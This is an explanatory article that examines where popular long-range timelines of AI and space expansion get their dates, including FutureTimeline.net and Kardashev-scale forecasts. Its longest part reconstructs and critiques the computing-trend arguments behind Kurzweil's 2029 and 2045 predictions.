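# Long-range timelines of artificial intelligence and space expansion, from 2030 to the far future

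## What long-range AI timelines are and the milestones they use

Long-range AI timelines are popular accounts of the future that assign dates to the progress of artificial intelligence and, later, to the spread of civilisation through space. A typical one is *Future of Artificial Intelligence (2030 — 10,000 A.D.+)*, a video by the YouTube channel Future Business Tech. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, reproduces the video's description on its website, with a list of six sources. These are the website FutureTimeline.net and five books: *The Singularity Is Near* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, three titles by the physicist Michio Kaku, and *AI 2041* by Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan. The video was online by February 2023, when the Lifeboat Foundation's *This video explores Artificial Super Intelligence* (2023) linked to it.

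### The genre and its audience

Tim Enalls, who created the channel Future Business Tech and researches and writes its videos, gives his background as business intelligence and data analytics. In early 2025 the view counts on the channel's page ranged from a few thousand for the newest video to 1.7 million for the most watched. Besides *The 20 Greatest Technologies of All Time*, the channel has videos about life in a "Type 1" or "Type 2" civilisation and about Mars from 2030 to 3000. A longer video runs from 2030 to a billion years ahead. In its chapter list, which the Lifeboat Foundation also reproduces, the chapter on 2200 begins only after an hour and 49 minutes, while the chapters on the year 3000, the year 10,000 and one million years last between seven and eight minutes each.

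Other producers use the same form. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a Venture City video on Rumble, covers 2028 to "3000+". Isaac Arthur's *1 Million A.D* (2026) discusses galaxy-spanning civilisations and post-human minds, and WatchMojo's *Everyday Life In a Type III Civilization* depicts daily life at the far end of the scale.

FutureTimeline.net covers similar topics in text. It sorts its entries into the 21st century, the 22nd century, "The Far Future" and "Beyond". *Beyond 10,000 AD* (Brown, 2011), a post for the Long Now Foundation, quoted the site's description of itself as "part fact and part fiction" and as drawing on current trends and advances such as Moore's law (the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip).

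A single year can mix different kinds of prediction. The entries for 2045, under the heading *An inflection point for human-AI interactions*, place human-level AI alongside the extension of a Japanese maglev railway to Osaka and a Chinese flyby of Uranus, which are projects with planners and schedules. In Future Timeline's *Beyond 1,000,000 AD*, a galaxy-wide civilisation in the year 1,000,000 is listed just before the approach of the star Gliese 710 in 1,400,000. Astronomers can work out the star's path from its measured motion. The civilisation can't be predicted this way, but the two entries have the same layout and date style. Another website, *An Illustrated Speculative Timeline of Future Technology and Social Change*, is more explicit about the basis for its entries, with a notice that its material after 2600 comes largely from extrapolating its own earlier trends and storylines.

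The videos and websites get much of their authority from the books. Kurzweil argues from the growth of computing power, while Kaku interviewed more than 300 scientists, thinkers and "dreamers" for *Physics of the Future*, according to Gershenfeld's (2011) review in *Physics Today*. Some of the same milestones appear in research papers such as *From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025), which discusses humanity's possible path to planetary and then stellar energy use.

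### The milestones

**Human-level AI**, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Definitions vary, which explains part of the 16-year gap between Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Future Timeline's date of 2045. Kurzweil's date refers to a machine that passes a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. In Future Timeline's account, chatbots pass the Turing test many years before 2045, but the site applies the term AGI only once robots can also identify objects and situations in near real time and carry out many tasks without supervision.

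**Superintelligence** is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In most of these timelines it follows from human-level AI, because a machine that can do all intellectual work can also do AI research.

The **technological singularity** is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress would be too fast for people to foresee. Kurzweil dates it to 2045. Future Timeline uses the same year but describes life carrying on as normal for most people, although what counts as normal is changing unusually fast.

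The **Kardashev types** rank civilisations by the power they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed them in 1964 to aid the search for extraterrestrial signals. In the modern version, a Type I civilisation uses about 10^16 watts, roughly the scale of a planet's energy supply. Type II uses about 10^26 watts, the scale of a star, and Type III about 10^36 watts, the scale of a galaxy. Kaku says there are three classes because ordinary matter clumps into planets, stars and galaxies, and energy sources therefore come in those sizes too.

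Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts and would need 500 times as much to reach Type I. Type II requires ten billion times the power of Type I, and Type III requires ten billion times the power of Type II. A continuous version of the scale puts humanity at roughly 0.7. Kardashev's own threshold for Type I was lower. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) explains that he set it at the energy available to humanity in 1964, so by his definition the present world is already a Type I civilisation. Popular timelines use the higher, modern threshold.

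A **Dyson swarm** is a huge number of separate collectors orbiting a star to capture most of its light. It is the usual picture of how a civilisation would reach Type II. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who in a short 1960 paper, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, imagined the mass of Jupiter spread around the Sun, at twice the Earth's distance, as a shell two to three metres thick. Future Timeline's *Freeman Dyson, 1923–2020* (2020) distinguishes a solid, enclosed sphere from a swarm of orbiting satellites. The solid version is common in popular timelines. The far-future pages of FutureTimeline.net describe a hollow shell with a habitable inner surface, and in *Y3K* the novelist Robert J. Sawyer has people demolish the Earth, Uranus and Neptune to build a thin shell.

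A **self-replicating probe** is an automated spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. Such probes appeal to writers of timelines because they can multiply exponentially without further launches from Earth. If each probe makes one copy and both carry on, 37 rounds of copying turn a single probe into more than 10^11, about one for every star in a common estimate for the Milky Way. On FutureTimeline.net, self-replicating ships also build the Dyson sphere, with material from the asteroids and the outer solar system.

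### How the story links them

In the usual timeline, an AI system reaches human level and designs a better one, superintelligence follows, and research and industry speed up. Faster industry, and the computers that run it, need more energy. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so industry expands into space to capture the rest. Once it has captured the output of one star, further growth means going to others. Venture City's video follows this sequence but also has people upload their minds and merge them with AI. The hybrid minds spread through the cosmos and live in Dyson spheres and "Matrioshka brains", which are nested shells of computers around a star that run on its light.

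The energy milestones in these timelines do not depend on AI. Dyson based his shell on ordinary growth. He calculated that at one per cent a year, population and industry expand by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years, and that population pressure then drives a species to use all the light of its star. He was describing what astronomers might find elsewhere, not forecasting humanity's future, and wrote, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system". Later timelines include the shell without this disclaimer, and use AI to explain why growth might be much faster than one per cent a year.

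More intelligence may not lead to more energy use. Koberlein observes in *Just Our Type* that low-power computing and better efficiency allow energy use to level off or fall while technology keeps advancing. A civilisation could then have superintelligence and stay well below Type I. If he is right, the AI dates and the Kardashev dates are separate predictions, and an early date for human-level AI is little guide to when anyone will build a Dyson swarm.

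### The competing dates

Published dates for these milestones differ widely, sometimes even for the same forecaster. According to HowStuffWorks, Kaku expects Type I within a century, Dyson put it at less than 200 years, and Kardashev expected Type II in 3,200 years. According to Future Timeline, Kaku expects Type I in about 200 years if energy use grows by roughly 3 per cent a year. The table gives all dates as calendar years, so those converted from waiting times are approximate.

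| Milestone | Date | Forecaster or timeline | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 | Kurzweil | A machine passes a demanding Turing test |
| Human-level AI | 2045 | Future Timeline | Robots do many tasks without supervision |
| Singularity | 2045 | Kurzweil | Progress becomes too fast to foresee |
| Type I | About 2100 | Kaku, in HowStuffWorks | "Within a mere century" |
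| Type I | About 2220 | Kaku, in Future Timeline | Energy use grows about 3% a year |
| Type I | 2371 at the earliest | Jiang and co-authors, in Koberlein | Growth within "realistic limitations" |
| Type II | 2200 | An article on the website KurzweilAI | Stellar-scale energy use |
| Type II | 3000 | Sawyer, in *Y3K* | Work on a Dyson sphere is under way |
| Type II | 3100 | FutureTimeline.net | Work on a Dyson sphere is under way |
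| Type II | About 5200 | Kardashev, in HowStuffWorks | 3,200 years, counted from 1964 |
| Type III | About 7800 | Kardashev | 5,800 years, counted from 1964 |
| Type III | 1,000,000 | Future Timeline | People's descendants have settled the Milky Way |
| Type III | 100,000 to 1,000,000 years from now | Kaku, in WatchMojo | Use of all the galaxy's available energy |

The dates vary more for later milestones. In the table, the earliest and latest dates for human-level AI are 16 years apart. The gap is about 270 years for Type I, about 3,000 for Type II, and more than 990,000 for Type III.

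Some widening is to be expected because forecasts of distant events can be off by more years. Ratios of waiting times are therefore a useful second comparison. Counted from 2026, the longest wait for human-level AI is about six times the shortest (19 years against three). The ratio is about five for Type I, about 18 for Type II and more than 170 for Type III. Even in proportion to the time involved, the forecasters agree much less about Types II and III than about human-level AI. These ratios are rough because they come from a handful of published dates, not a systematic sample, and the entries for one milestone do not always describe the same event. Sawyer's sphere, for instance, is still under construction in the year 3000, while Kardashev's figure is for when power use matches the Sun's output.

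### What could support a date

Several kinds of evidence bear on dates like these, but each applies to only some of the dates in the table. The evidence on human-level AI includes trends in computing power, measurements of what AI systems can do, and expert judgements, which may be collected in interviews, as Kaku did, or in formal surveys by research groups. Economic growth models address how capable machines might speed up industry. Statistics on world energy use give a starting point and a growth rate for the Kardashev types. Physical limits on how fast anyone could travel or build can rule out dates that are too early, but they cannot show that anyone will make the attempt. The history of spaceflight allows a comparison of what planners announced with what they flew. Futurists and AI researchers have also published dated predictions for decades, and many of those dates have passed, so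 readers can check how often the predictions were right.

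## Where the dates in popular timelines come from

Kurzweil and Kaku argue for their dates at book length. The year in *AI 2041* is the setting for ten short stories, which Lee and Chen published with essays in 2021. FutureTimeline.net, the remaining source for the Future Business Tech video, has numbered references for many of its dated entries, so readers can check what supports those dates.

According to Future Timeline (2017), the London-based writer and futurist William James Fox started the site in 2008 with a brief list of predictions. He and a small team, with help from outside contributors, have since extended the list to the end of the universe. The site's description of itself as "part fact and part fiction", which Brown quoted in 2011, also appears in MetaFilter's *The Shape of Things To Come* (2012). In the same text, the site's writers promise references "where possible" but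 don't explain which entries are fact and which are fiction.

Scientists can compute some of the dates in popular timelines from known motions or rates of decay. Governments and companies have announced others as plans. Some dates extend a measured trend into the future, and the rest are invented.

### Computed dates and announced plans

Some dates in popular timelines come from astronomy and don't depend on anything people do. Pluto takes 248 years to orbit the Sun and was last inside Neptune's orbit from 1979 to 1999. Adding 248 to both years gives 2227 and 2247, the dates in Future Timeline's *The Far Future*. Future Timeline's *2040-2049* cites NASA for the total solar eclipse of 12 August 2045 and gives the longest totality as six minutes and 5.5 seconds.

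Some astronomical dates are less exact than they look. In Future Timeline's *Beyond*, the comet Tsuchinshan–ATLAS returns in 82,684, which is 2024 plus an orbital period of 80,660 years. The period comes from an analysis that the timeline's source called "preliminary". The same page places the effects of the star Eta Carinae's explosion on our part of the galaxy between the years 10,000 and 15,000, although astronomers can't calculate when the star will explode.

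An announced plan has an organisation behind it, but its date can slip. Future Timeline's *2020-2029 timeline contents*, in an edition from about early 2024, lists several projects that its *2030-2039 timeline contents* places years later.

| Project | Date in the 2020s list | Date in the 2030s list | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | 2025 (switched on) | 2034 (research begins) | 9 |
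| Launch of the Athena X-ray observatory | 2028 | 2037 | 9 |
| Stad Ship Tunnel in Norway | 2026 | 2031 | 5 |
| Power cable from Australia to Asia | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| Poland's new central airport | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| Last *Avatar* film | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |

The average delay in the table is six years. That probably overstates how late such projects usually are, because a project from the 2020s list can only reappear in the 2030s list if its date has moved into the next decade. The space telescope PLATO slipped by only one year, from 2026 in the older list to 2027 in Future Timeline's *2020-2029*. Still, these projects have builders and budgets, and some of their dates slipped by most of a decade.

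### Dates that extend a trend

Future Timeline's entry for 2045 has vertical farms, which grow crops in stacked layers, usually indoors, producing more than 10 per cent of the world's crops by value. This figure is based on a market-research forecast for 2023 to 2032 and on assumed growth of more than 25 per cent a year throughout the 2020s and 2030s. The timeline also has Christianity close to disappearing from American culture by 2240, and its reference for this is a 2009 Gallup poll.

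Future Timeline uses the same method to date crewed flights to other stars, in 2200–2225, but over a much longer period. The fuel is antimatter, which releases enormous energy when it annihilates on contact with ordinary matter. In the timeline, world production rises from one gram to tens of kilotonnes a year within a century. That is growth by a factor of at least ten billion, or a doubling about every three years. The reference reads "Extrapolated from long-term trend in antimatter production capacity" and cites the site's own entry for 2130, so even the starting point of the extrapolation is a prediction. The other four references in the 2200–2225 entry are about real stars that the crews might visit, and they support the choice of destination but not the date.

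The site links the end of paid work in 2200 to a shrinking working week. It says the average in developed countries falls below 30 hours by 2050 and to 20 hours by 2100. A straight line through those two figures reaches zero in 2200, which may be how the writers chose the year. They cite US government statistics on household spending from 1950 to 2012, which support the claim that basic goods take a falling share of income. They also claim that people have left "traditional economic and monetary systems" behind, citing a clip from *The Neutral Zone*, an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which may illustrate the idea but isn't evidence for it.

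In the entry for 2220, computers reach their physical limit. The limit, about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer, comes from physics, and the entry cites a paper in *Nature*. The year seems to come from a line it quotes from *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark: "We'll get there in a couple of centuries". The entry puts the gain over a supercomputer of two centuries earlier at 33 orders of magnitude. That would take a doubling about every 22 months for 200 years, so the date depends on something like Moore's law holding for that long.

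Future Timeline's 2045 entry on AI is based on almost the same rate. In it, robots can work unsupervised after computing power has improved ten-thousand-fold over 25 years, doubling about every 23 months. The entry cites the site's own chart of Moore's law from 1970 to 2100, more than half of which is projection. When Fox's team announced the section for such charts in 2017, they said one purpose was to let predictions on the timeline refer to the charts. Seven of the 2045 entry's 15 references lead to other parts of the site.

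The writers take 2045 as the year of the singularity from Kurzweil's 2005 book, although they also note that he was often too optimistic, citing a Reddit thread and a YouTube video. For their statement that the robots of 2045 are "almost undeniably" AGI, they cite a journal article about a survey of AI researchers.

### Dates with nothing behind the year

The 2210 entry, about a worldwide effort to bring back extinct species and lost habitats, has no references. It also mentions, as background, that superintelligent entities are in charge of business and government. The interstellar entry is based on a trend but also includes invented events, such as "at least one notable mission failure".

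The date of 3100 for the Dyson sphere is harder to trace. The site gives the sphere's power as 386 yottajoules per second, or 3.86 × 10^26 watts, which is the Sun's output and would be the same at any date. On its page for the year 1,000,000 and beyond, Future Timeline supports a later entry with an estimate by Kaku, who expects Type II in "a few thousand years" with growth of about 3 per cent a year. That is well after 3100, but his growth rate implies an earlier date. If energy use grows by 3 per cent a year from today's 2 × 10^13 watts, it reaches 10^26 watts in about 990 years, or around 3015, which is roughly in line with the site's date. The walls made of unknown states of matter and the superintelligence that directs the building work are inventions.

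The site dates Type III to the year 1,000,000, near the top of Kaku's range of 100,000 to a million years. A date at the bottom of the range would be just as faithful to the source and about 900,000 years earlier.

Future Timeline dates the arrival of trillions of uncrewed, self-replicating ships at the centre of the galaxy to the year 30,000. The entry's four references cover the galactic centre, self-replicating probes, star clusters, and Kurzweil's idea that intelligence will one day make the universe "wake up", but none of them supports the date. The date may come from the distance to the galactic centre, which is 27,000 to 28,000 light years. Ships that left around 2200 would have to travel at almost the speed of light to arrive by 30,000, with hardly any time to stop and copy themselves.

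The science-fiction author Drew Wagar (2016) was franker about such predictions in *The next 5,000 years*, a guest piece for the site. Before describing the next five, 50, 500 and 5,000 years, he called the attempt "a fun exercise" and warned that it would almost certainly be wrong.

### How mixed pages make invention look like calculation

Future Timeline has 17 entries between the years 10,000 and 900,000. Sixteen are about natural processes or things people have already launched, transmitted or released. The other is the arrival of the AI fleet at the galactic centre. It comes directly after the arrival of a radio message at the star cluster M13, about 25,000 light years away. Astronomers sent that message from the Arecibo Observatory in 1974, and its travel time follows from the distance and the speed of light. The two entries look alike, as do those for Gliese 710 and the galaxy-wide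 civilisation, although nobody has built the fleet's ships.

The mixing also happens within entries. The Pluto entry opens with the orbital calculation, continues with the planet's thin atmosphere, and then describes robots drilling into its interior for nitrogen and water. The reference cited for these materials is a diagram of Pluto's internal structure, which shows that the ice may be there but gives no evidence about whether anyone will mine it by the 2220s.

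Predictions about astronomical events sometimes depend on invented ones. In a footnote on Eta Carinae, the writers say that radiation from the star's explosion probably won't harm the Earth, partly because a Dyson shell or similar structure will "likely" protect the solar system by then.

Some readers seem to take the references as a sign of reliability, though it is hard to know how much the references affect readers overall. Notable Life's *This Website Will Tell You the Future of the World* recommended the site as "complete with sources and factual details". LessonUp's teaching slides, *CPS 4 Dream jobs unit 5*, include the 2029 entry on human-like AI in a lesson about developments that will affect students' working lives. These are only two examples, and the teacher may have added warnings in class.

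### Timelines elsewhere

Wikipedia's far-future timeline relies more on natural science, mainly astrophysics, geology, particle physics and evolutionary biology. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Is What the End of All Time Looks Like* described its predictions as scientifically based and listed some of them. In 50,000 years, Niagara Falls will have worn away the rock between it and Lake Erie. In 50 million years, Africa's collision with Eurasia will close the Mediterranean. Between these two events, the article listed humanity becoming a Type III, or galactic, civilisation in 100,000 to one million years. Kaku gives the same range, so both timelines may have taken this prediction from him.

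Many of the geological dates are also extrapolations, but they deserve more trust than the working-hours date. Erosion and the movement of continents are physical processes that have gone on for far longer than anyone has kept labour statistics. Working hours depend on wages, laws and what people want, all of which can change within a generation.

Even the geological dates depend on nobody interfering. In Future Timeline, the faces on Mount Rushmore erode away by the year 7,200,000, "absent human intervention". In the same timeline, humanity's descendants have by then controlled the galaxy for more than six million years. A civilisation that powerful could presumably preserve or remove a cliff, so taking the invented entries seriously makes some of the geological ones less certain.

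Other writers on the far future offer dates with less support. In an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), unnamed "forward thinkers" expect Type I by 2100, Type II by 2200 and Type III by 3000. In IEET's *Radical Life Extension*, nanorobots finish a Dyson-type structure in 2400, two centuries after the first article's date for Type II, yet Type III still arrives by 3000. The story gets around the roughly 100,000 years light takes to cross the Milky Way by giving people wormholes and time travel. Dates can differ even within one author's project. In *Daily Life in the Year 3000*, Sawyer (2000) describes the Sun as already enclosed by a Dyson sphere, while elsewhere in *Y3K* construction is still under way.

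### How the AI entries have changed

Fox's team can move an entry when planners announce a delay. For human-like AI, the team kept the year at 2029 across three versions of the entry but changed the description. In October 2014, Daily Protein Science's *Human-like AI is becoming a reality* (2014) reproduced the entry as it then stood. It said a computer passes the Turing test "for the first time", although some of its answers to obscure questions may seem childlike. In the undated version on the LessonUp slides, computers pass the test "easily". By about early 2024, the title in Future Timeline had changed from "Human-like AI is becoming a reality" to "Human-like AI is a reality".

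The unchanged date is little evidence for or against 2029. It is also Kurzweil's date. When a tunnel is delayed, the writers can copy its new official date, but a decade of unexpected developments in AI gave them no such date to copy. The stronger wording does suggest that they came to expect more of AI by 2029 than they had in 2014.

Whether 2029 is too early or too late depends on the version of the test. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus about the demanding version in Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In late 2025, 525 participants together put the chance of an AI passing before 2030 at 85 per cent. They thought the entry, at least in its 2014 form, would probably come true on time or early.

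The 2045 entry seems to date from a rewrite in 2021, because all its outside references on AI were accessed on 23 September 2021. ChatGPT was released more than a year later. Progress in chatbots since the rewrite doesn't contradict the entry, because its date for AGI depends on robots.

The 2030s list also emphasises machines and markets. Its entries include AI-designed antibiotics on prescription (2030), generative AI as a trillion-dollar market (2031), a billion service robots (2034), robots that dominate the battlefield (2035), zettascale supercomputers (2036) and the near-disappearance of manufacturing jobs in the West (2039). Most of these are hard to call overtaken by late 2026, since drugs need trials and a billion robots need factories to build them. The market entry could come true early or late depending on whether "market" means only sales of AI services or also the chips and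 data centres that run them.

The supercomputer entry is the best candidate. A zettascale machine performs 10^21 operations per second, a thousand times as many as an exascale one. The first petascale computer, a thousand times slower than an exascale one, ran in 2008, and the site's 2020s list puts the first exascale computer in 2022. Adding another 14 years gives 2036, the entry's date. But Oracle was already advertising a "zettascale" AI cluster in 2024, based on much less precise arithmetic than supercomputer rankings use. The entry's date is 12 years too late by that looser standard, though no machine had yet reached zettascale by the rankings' standard.

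None of the titles in Future Timeline's list for the 2030s is about AI systems that write software, which is the clearest sign of the list's age, since many programmers were using such systems every day by 2026.

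## How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045 from computing trends

Future Timeline takes 2029 and 2045 from Kurzweil, who based both years mainly on the falling price of computing. He first published the 2029 date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), as the year by which a machine would pass the Turing test. His fullest argument is in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he estimates how many calculations a brain performs each second, works out when $1,000 will buy a computer that fast, and allows about a decade more for software. He derived 2045 from the same price trend, using a much higher threshold.

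### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the trend behind both dates the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) describes technology as an evolutionary process in which people use the tools from one stage to build the next. Better computers help engineers design better computers, so computing power per dollar grows exponentially. As computing gets cheaper, people also put more resources into improving it, which shortens the doubling time. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth.

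Kurzweil's evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century, which showed how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines ran on five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, after which a sixth technology, three-dimensional molecular circuits, would continue the trend.

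He also applied the law far beyond computing. In the same essay he claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the 21st century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Nobody has a way to measure "years of progress", but the 2029 and 2045 dates depend on the measurable price of computing rather than on that figure.

### How much computing a brain does

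In the 2005 book, Kurzweil gives three estimates of the brain's computing power. Each starts from a small part of the nervous system that researchers had imitated in software, or at least analysed, and scales it up to the whole brain.

| Part of the nervous system | Calculations per second for that part | How it scales up | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing in the retina (Hans Moravec) | 10^9 | The brain is 75,000 times heavier | About 10^14 |
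| Regions that locate sounds (Lloyd Watts) | 10^11 | The regions hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons | About 10^14 |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum (University of Texas) | 10^8 | The brain has about 10^11 neurons | About 10^15 |

Moravec, a roboticist, calculated that this part of the retina detects edges and motion ten million times a second. From his experience with robot vision, he estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which gives the 10^9 in the table.

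To be cautious, Kurzweil used 10^16 calculations per second, at least ten times any of these results. He also estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10^19, based on about 10^14 connections, each able to fire 200 times a second, with 1,000 calculations per signal. He thought copying a particular person's mind might require this much, but matching human abilities would not.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but all rest on the assumption that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing per gram, or per neuron, as the parts researchers understand best. Reasoning and planning may need a different amount of computing than seeing edges and locating sounds. Kurzweil anticipated this objection and argued that even a large error would matter little. If his figure were a thousand times too low, he wrote, the Singularity would come only about eight years later, and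 if it were a billion times too low, about 21 years later. These short delays depend on the assumption that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

### The steps to 2029

Kurzweil starts with the personal computer of 2005, which performed more than 10^9 calculations per second. In his chart, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second by 2025. He then brings the estimate forward from 2025 to about 2020 by including specialised chips and idle computers on the internet. Specialised chips, like those already used for video game graphics, could make repetitive calculations a thousand times faster and save about eight years. Idle computers could add another factor of about 100 to 1,000.

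Kurzweil allows about a decade for the last step, software. On a question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year and that researchers had modelled about two dozen brain regions. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Engineers, he thought, would then use the brain's methods in machines and reach human-level AI by the end of the 2020s.

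The software forecast is the weakest step in Kurzweil's argument. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the argument with page references. It notes that he expects software to develop quickly but doesn't measure its progress in years or compare it with hardware progress. Exponential growth in brain data also doesn't show when there will be enough of it.

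Kurzweil also changed his hardware date while keeping 2029 as the final date. In 1999 he expected $4,000 to buy the equivalent of a human brain in 2019. A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil* (2004), a blog post that quotes a summary of his 2001 essay, gives 2023 for $1,000. By 2005 he had changed the year to 2020. These dates left ten, six and then nine years for software.

### The steps to 2045

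To arrive at 2045, Kurzweil compares the computing power of all the computers made in a year with that of all human brains. He counts 10^10 people at 10^16 calculations per second each, or 10^26 per second in total.

Kurzweil expects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend $10^12 a year on computing. That spending is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add about 10^26 calculations per second, equal to the capacity of all human brains. He doesn't call this the Singularity because he doesn't consider it a profound enough expansion of intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second. The same yearly spending would then buy 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he chose 2045 as the date of the Singularity.

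AI Impacts found no clear reason why the threshold should be a billion times humanity's brainpower. If people were adding the equivalent of humanity's brainpower every year in the early 2030s, the disruption could start then. The group suggests that the billion makes more sense as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened. It also notes that Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with the total stock of brains, though it expects this to make little difference in practice.

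Choosing a different threshold would move the date by several years. His chart has 33 doublings between 2025 and 2045, or about one every seven months. At that rate, a threshold of a million would give a date of about 2039, and a trillion would give about 2051.

### Which doubling time to use

The date of 2045 is much more sensitive to the doubling time. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil listed several electronics trends that ran at different speeds. The number of transistors in Intel's processors doubled every two years, and processor performance doubled every 1.8 years. The cost of a transistor cycle, which combines the price of transistors with their speed, halved every 1.1 years. He also compared a multimillion-dollar computer he had used at MIT in 1967 with his $2,000 notebook of 2004, and found that performance per dollar had doubled about every 18.5 months. He argued that better memory and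 software would bring that figure down.

The table applies some of these rates, without any acceleration, to a $1,000 computer that starts at 10^9 calculations per second in 2005.

| Doubling time | Origin | $1,000 buys 10^16 (one brain) | $1,000 buys 10^26 (all brains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets shorter over time | Kurzweil's 2005 chart | 2025 | Mid-2040s |
| 12 months | His rate for the early 2000s | 2028 | 2061 |
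| 13 months | Cost of a transistor cycle | 2031 | 2067 |
| 16 months | His 2024 book | 2036 | 2080 |
| 18.5 months | His computers of 1967 and 2004 | 2041 | 2092 |

Kurzweil put the 2005 computer at "more than" 10^9, so the calculated dates could be three to five years too late if the true figure was nearer 10^10. Even then, none of the constant rates gives 2045. Reaching that date requires the second exponential, in which the doubling time keeps falling.

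Kurzweil's later figures don't show that acceleration. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance was doubling about every 16 months. A yearly doubling from 2005 to 2023 would have given a factor of about 260,000. His new graph, which runs from 1939 to 2023, shows what he describes as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means steady exponential growth without the upward curve he reported in 2001.

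Kurzweil kept both dates anyway. In the new book he still expects a valid Turing test pass by 2029, but he now expects people to extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, where the 2005 threshold was a billion. If computing price-performance doubles every 16 months, it grows only about 4,000-fold from 2029 to 2045, so the price trend alone no longer gives the 2045 date. The rest would have to come from higher spending or more efficient software, and he may be right to expect both.

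Kurzweil's description of the dates has also changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on his forecasts, quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which is far more than passing a text conversation. The same essay quotes his older promise that people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. In an interview for BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he said that 2029 was "now starting to look like a conservative view", because other experts expected AGI in two or three years. He repeated 2045 but described it as the point "where we no longer have control of AI", a different event from the merger with AI that he describes in both books.

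### Data points and S-curves

Critics can fairly object that the 2024 graph shows the best price-performance anyone achieved, so its trend line describes record-holding machines rather than typical computers. Recent AI chips also get part of their speed from less precise arithmetic, which suits neural networks but would be useless for some scientific work, so the graph doesn't count the same kind of calculation throughout. Still, by Kurzweil's count, a dollar bought about 1.6 trillion times as much computing in 2023 as in 1959. A different choice of machines could easily change the doubling time from 12 months to 18, but no plausible choice would make a trend that large disappear.

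Another objection is that exponential growth ends. The number of rabbits in a new habitat grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off as food runs short, following an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, but he argues that a new one takes over each time, so the S-curves join into a longer exponential. He also argues that computing won't approach its physical limits until late this century.

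The argument's weak point is its assumption that a new computing technology will arrive in time to replace the current one. That happened four times in a century, but this doesn't guarantee it will happen again. Kurzweil expected molecular circuits to take over around 2020, yet in his 2024 book he still places the transistor's successor in the future. The trend continued because engineers kept improving silicon chips and made more use of specialised ones. The newest machines on one updated version of his graph are all Nvidia graphics processors, which descend from the video-game chips he had named as a shortcut.

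The writer Kevin Kelly raised a more mathematical problem in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. A steady exponential has no special point, because the past looks flat and the future looks steep from whatever year someone draws it. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer finds it difficult to see, rather than a point of infinite growth. This definition is coherent, but how far ahead people can see is a matter of judgement, and nobody can read a date for it off the curve. In 2024 he nevertheless wrote that the world had entered "the sharply steepening part" of the exponential in the early 2020s, a description that would fit any decade on a true exponential.

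### Paul Allen's complexity brake

The best-known objection concerns software. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that fast hardware isn't enough, and that the software would have to come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because it would require scientific progress to accelerate massively.

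His reason was what he and Greaves called the complexity brake. In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argue that neuroscientists find more variation the closer they look, so understanding the brain is "getting harder as we learn more". If that is right, scanner capability and database size could double every year while understanding advanced slowly, whereas Kurzweil's argument for the software decade requires understanding to advance quickly as those tools improve.

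In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. The book does answer Allen's "complexity brake" argument. Kurzweil estimates that the compressed human genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information, while the brain is about a billion times more complex, so most of that complexity must come from repetition and learning. The cerebellum, for example, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

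The genome argument puts a limit on how long the brain's instructions can be, but short instructions could be just as hard to understand as long ones. Kurzweil himself discusses cellular automata, very simple programs that can produce patterns nobody can predict without running every step.

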